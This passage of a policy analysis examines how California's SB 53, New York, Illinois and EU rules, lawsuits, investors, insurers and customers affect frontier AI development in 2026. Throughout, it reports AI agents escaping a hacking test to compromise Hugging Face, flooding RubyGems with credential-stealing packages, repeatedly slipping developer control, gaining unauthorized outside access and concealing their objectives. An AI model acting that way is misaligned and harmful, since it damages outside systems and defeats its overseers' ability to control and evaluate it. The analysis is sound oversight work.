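Even if the fourth definition had clearly applied, California might have learned of the hack after the public did. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its account, California's reporting deadline would have been 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's public announcement. New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 19 July, two days before the announcement.

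An earlier reporting trigger would have made more difference. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, before the agents compromised Hugging Face. An official who understood the warning could have called OpenAI and asked why the test was still running, but no state official could have ordered the company to stop it.

The public instead learned of the hack because the victim had good security staff and both companies chose to talk. OpenAI's first account left out a great deal. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for more information. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and let METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour, but limited their review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The two reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's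 safeguards had worked or how competently it had investigated and fixed the problem.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems. Other incidents took longer to come out. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May attack in which agents took over a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover any of these events either. In July, KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often such escapes happened at companies that didn't disclose them.

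Voluntary disclosure also penalizes the most open companies. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those who don't. After seeing OpenAI's experience that summer, an executive might reasonably decide to disclose nothing.

The hack slowed OpenAI down. In its announcement of 21 July, the company said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Some of that slowdown would have happened without publicity, because OpenAI needed to secure its own systems. SB 53 hadn't forced the disclosure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law's approach, still say California has yet to secure sufficient reporting of serious incidents.

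### Whether European rules would have caught it

OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. It was probably required to do so under the Commission's interpretation of the law, though LawAI's analysis shows how uncertain that duty is.

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents". But its definition predates the rules for general-purpose models, and legislators never adapted it. An incident is serious if it leads to one of four things:

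- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, and lawyers generally take "property" here to mean physical objects. So the Act, read literally, wouldn't have required a report.

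The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be taking a risk by ignoring its interpretation.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models, which matters here because OpenAI's internal model did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to include the internal model too. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident.

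OpenAI has not always reported incidents. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported another incident, the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### Whom California protects

Officials rely partly on insiders to learn whether a company is obeying SB 53, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* noted before Newsom signed the bill. A year later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

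The act gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting either of two things:

- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- that the company has violated SB 53.

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause for their belief but don't have to prove it. The act doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

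California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and that now includes violations of SB 53. It therefore protects a salesperson who reports to the government that the company skipped a test promised in its framework. But if a dangerous model breaks no law, only covered employees are protected for reporting it, and the salesperson is not one of them.

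It isn't clear whom SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Neither reading covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. A contractor who discovers that a model can help make a biological weapon may have less protection than the company's employees, despite knowing more about the danger than any of them.

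Earlier drafts of SB 53 did cover contractors, along with board members and every employee. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower coverage to amendments in the first week of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Wiener said he couldn't remember the details of the late changes.

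SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a danger before it causes harm, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that they are unprotected until harm has occurred. However, the danger has to be catastrophic. An employee who foresees 20 deaths has no protection under this part of the act. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

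### New York, Illinois and older laws

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists a ban on firing employees who flag risks among the main requirements of the original RAISE Act bill, but the Act no longer contains that ban. New York's employees may still be better protected than California's, because New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public safety as well as violations of law, and extends to contractors. Starting in January 2027, Illinois's act will bar retaliation against employees who report dangers.

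| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A violation of law, including SB 53 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person |
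| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Any risk of serious harm |
| Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways | Employees and contractors | Any safety hazard or violation of law |

The San Francisco Public Press found SB 53 the weakest of the safety laws it examined. Under federal law, for example, an airline mechanic can report a loose panel without estimating how many deaths it might cause.

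Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But the state's penalty for retaliation is only up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the rest of the act. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a successful whistleblower could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts expensive litigation over what relief the act allows.

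The number of people who have used these protections since January 2026 is not public. SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports out of public records, and the attorney general's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

The most visible dissent has taken place outside SB 53's whistleblower process. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July calling for ways to slow AI development. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns, seven months after the company's lead safeguards researcher left. The law's whistleblower section didn't apply because neither a public letter nor a resignation is a report to the attorney general.

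### Whether fear of exposure restrains managers

A whistleblower law may matter most as a deterrent. For example, a manager might want to launch a model before the company has finished a test that its framework requires. If a dozen people know about the test, any of them could tell the attorney general, and the manager can't legally fire them for doing so. Waiting for the result may then seem safer than hoping that all twelve stay quiet.

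AI companies have unusually many potential whistleblowers. *More on SB 53*, a commentary critical of the act's whistleblower provisions, describes a culture in which staff see their work as transformational and possibly catastrophic. Employees with these beliefs are more likely to report a shortcut than employees of, say, a payroll software company.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation of the concern and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who had read such a warning would have difficulty claiming after an accident that they didn't know about the risk.

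This pressure should work best when a company is about to break a clear promise. It is much weaker when a project is dangerous but legal, because a protected report doesn't itself stop the project. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law.

SB 53 would have done little to help an employee who was worried about OpenAI's decision of 27 June. A member of the safety team who thought the hacking test should stop could have counted on the law's protection only if they had reasonable cause to believe that some suspicious network activity posed a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked OpenAI questions but had no power under the act to halt the test. A complaint through the anonymous channel might not have reached the directors until late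 September, two months after the attack. With or without the law, the quickest way to stop the test was to persuade a manager.

SB 53 had been in force for almost six months when OpenAI's staff let that test continue. Their decision is only weak evidence against the deterrent effect, since the people on call may not have thought about the law and didn't yet know what the agents would do. But it fits the idea that managers fear exposure mainly when they can see they are breaking a rule.

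The whistleblower provisions are therefore only as strong as the promises they help to enforce. When a company moves its promise to halt training out of the framework that SB 53 covers, breaking that promise is no longer a violation that an employee can report.

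## Whether lawsuits and investigations turn disclosures into a brake

SB 53 does not expressly let customers, investors or people harmed by a model sue its developer. In November 2026, however, California's attorney general and four nonprofits filed separate suits against OpenAI under older laws, which let a judge order a company to change its conduct. Published safety promises can help plaintiffs in such cases, because they can compare the promises with what the company did.

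### Who can sue

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and only for fines, except that employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for whistleblowing. Enforcement is also up to officials in New York, Illinois and the EU.

California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, may let someone other than the attorney general enforce SB 53. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute, even one that gives private parties no right to sue. California's separate law on disclosing AI training data has no enforcement clause, so LawAI expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. A plaintiff could likewise ask a judge to make a developer follow its SB 53 framework. The developer would reply that SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general. Even if the plaintiff won, the developer could amend the framework.

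A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show before a dangerous model has hurt anyone.

### How a framework becomes evidence

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, promises in its framework to have outside experts run a hacking test but skips it, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence case, the hospital must prove that Larkspur owed it a duty of care, that Larkspur was careless, and that the carelessness caused the damage.

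The framework helps the hospital most in arguing that Larkspur was careless. The legal standard is what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and the hospital can use the framework to show that Larkspur itself thought the test necessary. If rivals promised similar tests in their frameworks, the hospital can cite those too. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. Larkspur could also lose even if it had kept its promise, because a jury could find the whole framework too lax.

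California courts also presume negligence when a defendant has violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The hospital could argue that SB 53 is such a statute and that Larkspur violated it by ignoring its own framework. The hospital would still have to show that the test would have exposed the danger and led Larkspur to prevent it.

Damages could give Larkspur a much stronger reason to wait for the experts than a $1 million fine does. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting a week costs $10 million and skipping the test creates a 1% chance of an attack causing $2 billion in damage. If the victims would have a 50% chance of winning without the framework, the expected cost of skipping the test is $10 million, the same as the cost of waiting. If the broken promise raises their chance to 75%, the expected cost rises to $15 million, and Larkspur should wait. The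 delay would affect only the release, and Larkspur's researchers could keep working.

A published promise might create a new duty for the company. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who volunteers to protect others must do it with reasonable care. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco that June, includes this claim alongside negligence and product liability. To apply the doctrine to a framework, a plaintiff would generally have to show that they relied on the promise or that the company's poor performance increased the danger.

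At least one plaintiff has based a request for a pause on OpenAI's own safety plans. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explains that his public nuisance claim is meant to stop OpenAI's deployments in the state only until the company carries out the measures it has said are needed. These include the safety framework it has published and its earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research.

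### Misled customers and investors

The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that a company intended to deceive the public. A developer that sincerely but wrongly advertised its test environment as secure might therefore lose a lawsuit under this law, even if SB 53's good-faith defence protected it from a fine.

Investors can sue under federal securities law if a company misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. People who buy shares in a public offering generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them if the offering document was false. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, so a false claim about its safety testing could now expose it to such a suit. The claim would need to be specific enough to prove false, such as "outside experts test every model before release" rather than "we take safety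 seriously."

Companies protect themselves against investor lawsuits by disclosing risks prominently, but other plaintiffs, such as nonprofits, can use the same warnings against them. On 10 November, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quoted that warning as evidence that Anthropic knew how dangerous its work was.

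### What discovery adds

A plaintiff normally has to describe what the company did wrong before seeing any of its internal records. The company's published safety documents are most useful at this stage because they contain specific promises that the plaintiff can compare with a known accident. If the court denies the company's motion to dismiss, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant evidence.

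The plaintiff can then use the developer's framework to work out what to ask for. If Larkspur's framework gives a risk committee the final decision on internal deployment, the hospital can demand the committee's minutes, the test results it saw and any objections from staff. It can also ask for the unredacted versions of published documents, which SB 53 requires developers to keep. A judge can order Larkspur to hand over trade secrets and forbid the hospital to publish them.

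### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53.

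The state's case relies heavily on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and broke its own internal policies, and that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

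The investigation has already uncovered information that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Even so, the state complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

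The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled person as a separate violation. If a million customers were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

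A court order could affect development more than the penalties. The state wants OpenAI to end allegedly unlawful practices, and a judge who agreed could forbid tests of dangerous models until the company had adequate isolation and monitoring. SB 53 imposes no such gating duty inside the laboratory. If the judge only made OpenAI's current safeguards compulsory, the company wouldn't slow down any further, but it could no longer drop them to catch up with a rival.

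### Other powers and other states

Bonta had gained some influence over OpenAI's safety work a year earlier, when the company needed his approval to restructure. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state could demand this because OpenAI wanted its approval, but it has no such leverage when a company starts another training run.

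Other states have used their own consumer and product laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had released ChatGPT despite safety warnings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Among other changes, the state requested limits on collecting data from children under 13, which would alter the product but hardly slow research. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* questions whether product liability law, designed for physical goods, will work for a chatbot whose answers vary.

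Eleven days after Florida sued, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued another on 24 August about the Hugging Face hack. Answering a subpoena takes time from lawyers and some engineers, but the company can keep training models while it does so.

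### The suit to stop new models

The nonprofits want much more than Bonta does. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would slow frontier development directly. It would also weaken the objection that a company pausing alone only falls behind, because all five would have to stop, although developers elsewhere could continue.

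The groups say they suffered a loss because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, provided that an organization didn't spend those resources on the lawsuit itself.

Persuading a judge to halt an entire industry will be harder. California judges can decline unfair-competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies can also argue that the state considered stricter rules in SB 1047 and chose disclosure. The groups can answer that SB 53 leaves other laws in force and doesn't permit anyone to endanger the public. A narrower order about testing seems much more likely than a ban on new models.

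The groups don't seem to have got much of their material from the transparency laws. The warnings quoted at the start of their complaint come from interviews, blog posts, a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's share-sale filing. Altman's prediction that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, a decade before SB 53.

### Years in court, months between models

California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In roughly the same period, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, the suit was less than three weeks old and its claims were still allegations.

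California gives a plaintiff five years to bring a civil case to trial. If this one takes two, a developer that revises its framework as often as Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026 would publish about 20 new versions in that time. OpenAI could still owe penalties for what it did in July 2026, but a court order based on its old test environment might no longer matter.

A judge can act faster in an emergency. On 13 April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until at least 6 May. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that his former girlfriend had sued the week before. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order barely affected the company.

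An early order to stop training would be far more expensive. The judge would have to weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. California also generally requires private plaintiffs to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Four nonprofits could struggle to post a bond large enough for five companies of this size. The attorney general doesn't have to post one, so the state is better placed to win a quick order.

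Officials can also put pressure on a company without going to court. In January 2026, Bonta demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes, the same week he announced an investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the demand on criminal and civil laws other than SB 53. A company might obey such a letter at once if it has to add a filter, but it would have more reason to fight a demand to pause training.

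### Vaguer promises and fewer records

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a framework less useful. California's complaint uses OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies against the company, so a lawyer who reads it would advise developers to promise less. A promise that "we test models where appropriate" is much harder to break than "outside experts test every model", and it leaves researchers free to continue.

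Companies might also put fewer safety concerns in writing. An engineer's message that a test environment looks unsafe could become the most damaging evidence at a trial, so managers may prefer to discuss it by phone. They could route safety reviews through lawyers to try to keep them confidential, or skip a test whose result might be used against the company. Any of these would make it harder for staff to see a danger and stop work.

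Keeping no records is also risky, though. A developer accused of carelessness needs test results and minutes to show that it was careful, and a judge can punish it for destroying evidence when it already expects a lawsuit. The transparency laws also limit how much a company can leave out, but they don't force it to make a strict promise to halt.

Liability therefore seems more likely to make developers weaken their promises to pause than to make them stop routine testing. A completed test can help a company defend itself, while a promise to pause mainly gives a plaintiff something to enforce. The November suits give other developers another reason to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in keeping their strictest commitments out of their SB 53 documents.

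## How investors, insurers, customers and the public use the disclosures

An investor can sell shares in a day and many customers can switch to another model within weeks, whereas lawsuits take years. If a developer's disclosures led enough investors and customers to withhold their money, the developer might have to shrink or postpone its next training run. There is little sign that this has happened so far. Investors and insurers get much of their evidence from other sources, and a customer who dislikes one developer's safety record can usually buy from another.

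### What Anthropic told its investors

An investor can read a developer's frontier AI framework to see what might delay a product. For example, a promise not to release any model until outside experts have tested it could postpone launches.

Anthropic's investors had a fuller source in its S-1, the filing US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had 38 in a filing of more than 250 pages.

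Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents and government intervention. It added that a serious accident at any laboratory could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

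Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risk warnings in its IPO filing. They would have received these warnings without SB 53, because securities law already required the company to disclose major risks to its business. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, which may be because securities law protects shareholders.

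### Whether safety news moved the price

Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026, so there is only indirect evidence of how investors reacted to its earlier safety announcements. In February, Anthropic replaced the policy in which it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. By June, PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, was using a valuation of $965 billion. Dropping the promise evidently didn't deter investors, although Anthropic's rapid revenue growth could have hidden a modest effect.

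PitchBook also scored Anthropic on several business risks. It gave the company 8.0 for governance but expected the S-1 to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on who would control the company. Another score depended on whether Anthropic could avoid relying on too few suppliers. A capability threshold for biological weapons would not help an investor answer either question.

Investors reacted to revenue figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news that its revenue had grown by only 45% in three months.

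Anthropic's share price after trading began is a better test of whether investors punish caution. By 30 November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of their debut but stood about 45% above it on 4 December, so investors clearly did not abandon the company over the delay.

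These figures can't show whether the delay had a smaller effect. Anthropic's share price is so volatile that a fall as small as the 0.41% that followed imminent-danger orders at American mines couldn't be detected in two weeks of trading.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. Outside investors therefore can't vote for a slowdown or block one, and those who are unhappy could do little except sell.

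### Computing contracts that reward speed

Anthropic's financing makes a long pause expensive. Mills reports that the company had committed $750 billion to computing, and that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If the whole sum fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $205 million a day whether or not it was training a model. It could use the idle chips to serve customers during a pause, but only if there was enough demand.

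Anthropic also told investors that its success depended on having the best frontier models. Mowshowitz described its core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, and said Anthropic claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, but also thought the company was understating how much it would give up for safety. The training delay a month later fits the second judgement better.

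Investors who accept this plan have a reason to dislike strict promises in a framework, because a promise to pause could leave the developer paying for chips while its rivals move ahead. Disclosing the promise would then put pressure on the developer to weaken it.

### Insurers want their own evidence

Withholding insurance can stop an activity that requires it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny that insurance to tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

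Insurers can't block a training run by refusing cover, because developers can train models without it. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it faces in court. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies kept building models. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. Insurers could then demand safety measures before a developer went ahead, but none of the transparency laws requires developers to buy insurance.

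So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found insurers split, with no clear standard.

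The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. A hospital that can't insure a diagnostic chatbot may decide not to buy one, and if enough hospitals did the same, developers would have less money for training. CSIS warns that this could slow adoption across the American economy.

Insurers are retreating from AI partly because they lack information. They can't see which models a client uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safety controls exist. SB 53's reports are little help, since they describe a developer's model and not a hospital's use of it. If better disclosure let insurers judge these risks, they could offer more cover and hospitals could buy more AI. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed outside verifiers for this reason. Transparency might well speed AI up by making it easier to insure.

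The insurers that do cover AI collect their own evidence. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures, and underwriters at Beazley ask applicants how they govern their use of AI. In June 2026, the insurance broker Gallagher Re found that underwriters couldn't evaluate frontier models, partly because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. Insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by then, so any disclosures developers had published under it had not solved the problem.

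New firms are trying to supply the evidence underwriters need to price AI risks. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose company is one of them. She has an interest in describing the existing evidence as inadequate, but her account matches Gallagher Re's.

Insurers also probably wouldn't demand much caution, even with better information. According to CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) also point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't focus on making developers liable for harm. SB 53 therefore does little by itself to raise the claims an insurer expects to pay.

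Insurance for company directors may be the exception. Abrams (2025), writing in the D&O Diary, a blog about this kind of cover, warned that the documents SB 53 requires could lead to claims if they differed from what the board knew. An insurer worried about such claims might charge more or ask for proof that the company keeps its promises. Anthropic has disclosed that its directors' cover is getting more expensive, but that could have many causes in a company preparing to sell shares.

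### What customers can learn and demand

A company choosing a model can read about its intended and restricted uses in the developer's transparency report. The rest of the material may be less relevant. Anthropic says its SB 53 framework assesses the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But a bank choosing a customer service chatbot would first want to know how often it gives wrong answers and what happens to customers' data.

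Brookings predicted that transparency reports would become a normal expectation when companies buy AI, raise money or acquire one another. A buyer could also write the developer's framework into the contract. If Larkspur, the fictional developer, promised a bank that it would follow its framework, skipping a test it required would break the contract as well as the law. The bank could then end the contract or claim damages without waiting for the attorney general to act. Large AI contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how common such clauses are.

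Customers are unlikely to win strict clauses, such as one requiring a pause in training, because they have little bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the amount it paid in the previous twelve months. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of firms sell frontier models.

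*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online commentary from June 2026, examines whether anyone has the authority to stop Anthropic's next model before release under a rule the company has accepted in advance. It similarly concludes that neither customers nor the companies financing Anthropic's computing are set up to do this.

The US government is a much more powerful customer, and it used that power to oppose limits on AI use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use existing models, so it is not direct evidence about frameworks,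 but it gave developers an example of strict safety terms displeasing a buyer.

### Losing customers to a rival

Customers who react to a disclosure slow the whole field only if they spend less on AI in total. Suppose two rival AI developers, Larkspur and Teasel, each have $3 billion in annual sales and spend 40% of that on developing new models. Larkspur then publishes an alarming report and loses a tenth of its sales.

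| What the customers do | Larkspur's development budget | Teasel's development budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Larkspur | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Switch to Teasel | $1.08 billion | $1.32 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Stop buying AI | $1.08 billion | $1.20 billion | $2.28 billion |

If the customers switch to Teasel, Larkspur slows down but Teasel can speed up. The most capable models might arrive later if Larkspur was in the lead, or sooner if Teasel was. If the customers stop buying AI, the total budget falls by 5%. A disclosure at one company would slow both substantially only if it made customers distrust the other as well.

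The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers switch AI developers over safety disclosures. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which was more alarming than anything in a typical transparency report. Anthropic, which courts businesses by emphasizing safety, was an obvious alternative. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and attributes this mainly to the practical quality of its models. OpenAI might have done even better without the hack, but customers did not move en masse to the company with the stronger reputation for safety.

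### Scorecards and public opinion

Few members of the public will read a frontier AI framework, so most depend on others to interpret it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, probably the best-known scorecard, has a panel of experts grade developers. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the highest overall grade was a C+.

SB 53 should make it easier to compare companies' disclosures, because every large developer now has to cover the same topics. But experts still have to judge whether one company's threshold for dangerous hacking is stricter than another's.

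A low grade can embarrass a company, but its effect on development is uncertain. The institute criticized developers that weakened or abandoned promises to pause, but this doesn't seem to have restored any of those promises. A ranking may also simply encourage people to switch companies, as in the Larkspur and Teasel example.

California's anonymized summaries of critical safety incidents, which start in 2027, could reduce demand for AI generally rather than for a particular developer's products. A reader who learned of twelve serious incidents wouldn't know which developer to avoid and might trust all of them less, which would be unfair to any developer that had no incidents.

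Campaigners have used the documents more than consumers have. The Midas Project, for example, used them in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. There has been no well-known boycott over a framework or transparency report, and no widely reported fall in a product's use after one was published. Surveys can show that people are worried about AI, but those who keep paying for chatbots still help fund the development of new models.

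### Whether a good safety record pays for faster development

Disclosure might help a careful developer attract customers and investors. SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which gives buyers more reason to believe a developer's description of its safeguards. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors already see good governance as a sign of long-term stability. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a Senate subcommittee that where AI governance is robust, "growth and adoption are stronger and faster".

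An alarming disclosure can also be good advertising. When OpenAI announced that Astra could break into well-defended software, it also told security teams that the model could find flaws in their own systems. Mowshowitz lists Astra's impressive performance as one of the reasons for Anthropic's difficult quarter.

When a company's safety record wins a customer from a rival, the industry's total revenue doesn't grow. A good record speeds up AI development across the industry only if it attracts new buyers or investors, or if the winning company spends more of the money on development than the loser would have. Anthropic's case shows that a reputation for safety doesn't protect a company whose models disappoint.

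Extra money may not speed up AI development much in the short term. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, while the company warned that computing power was expensive and in high demand. Money matters more over several years, because Anthropic's computing commitments were nearly six times its cash. A disclosure that won or lost the company a few hundred million dollars in sales would make little difference to sums of that size.

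## The pace of AI progress before and after the laws took effect

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models about as often after the transparency laws took effect as before, and the models improved faster. This suggests that the laws did not slow frontier AI by much. But so much else changed in those two years that a modest slowdown might not show in the figures.

### How often new flagships appeared

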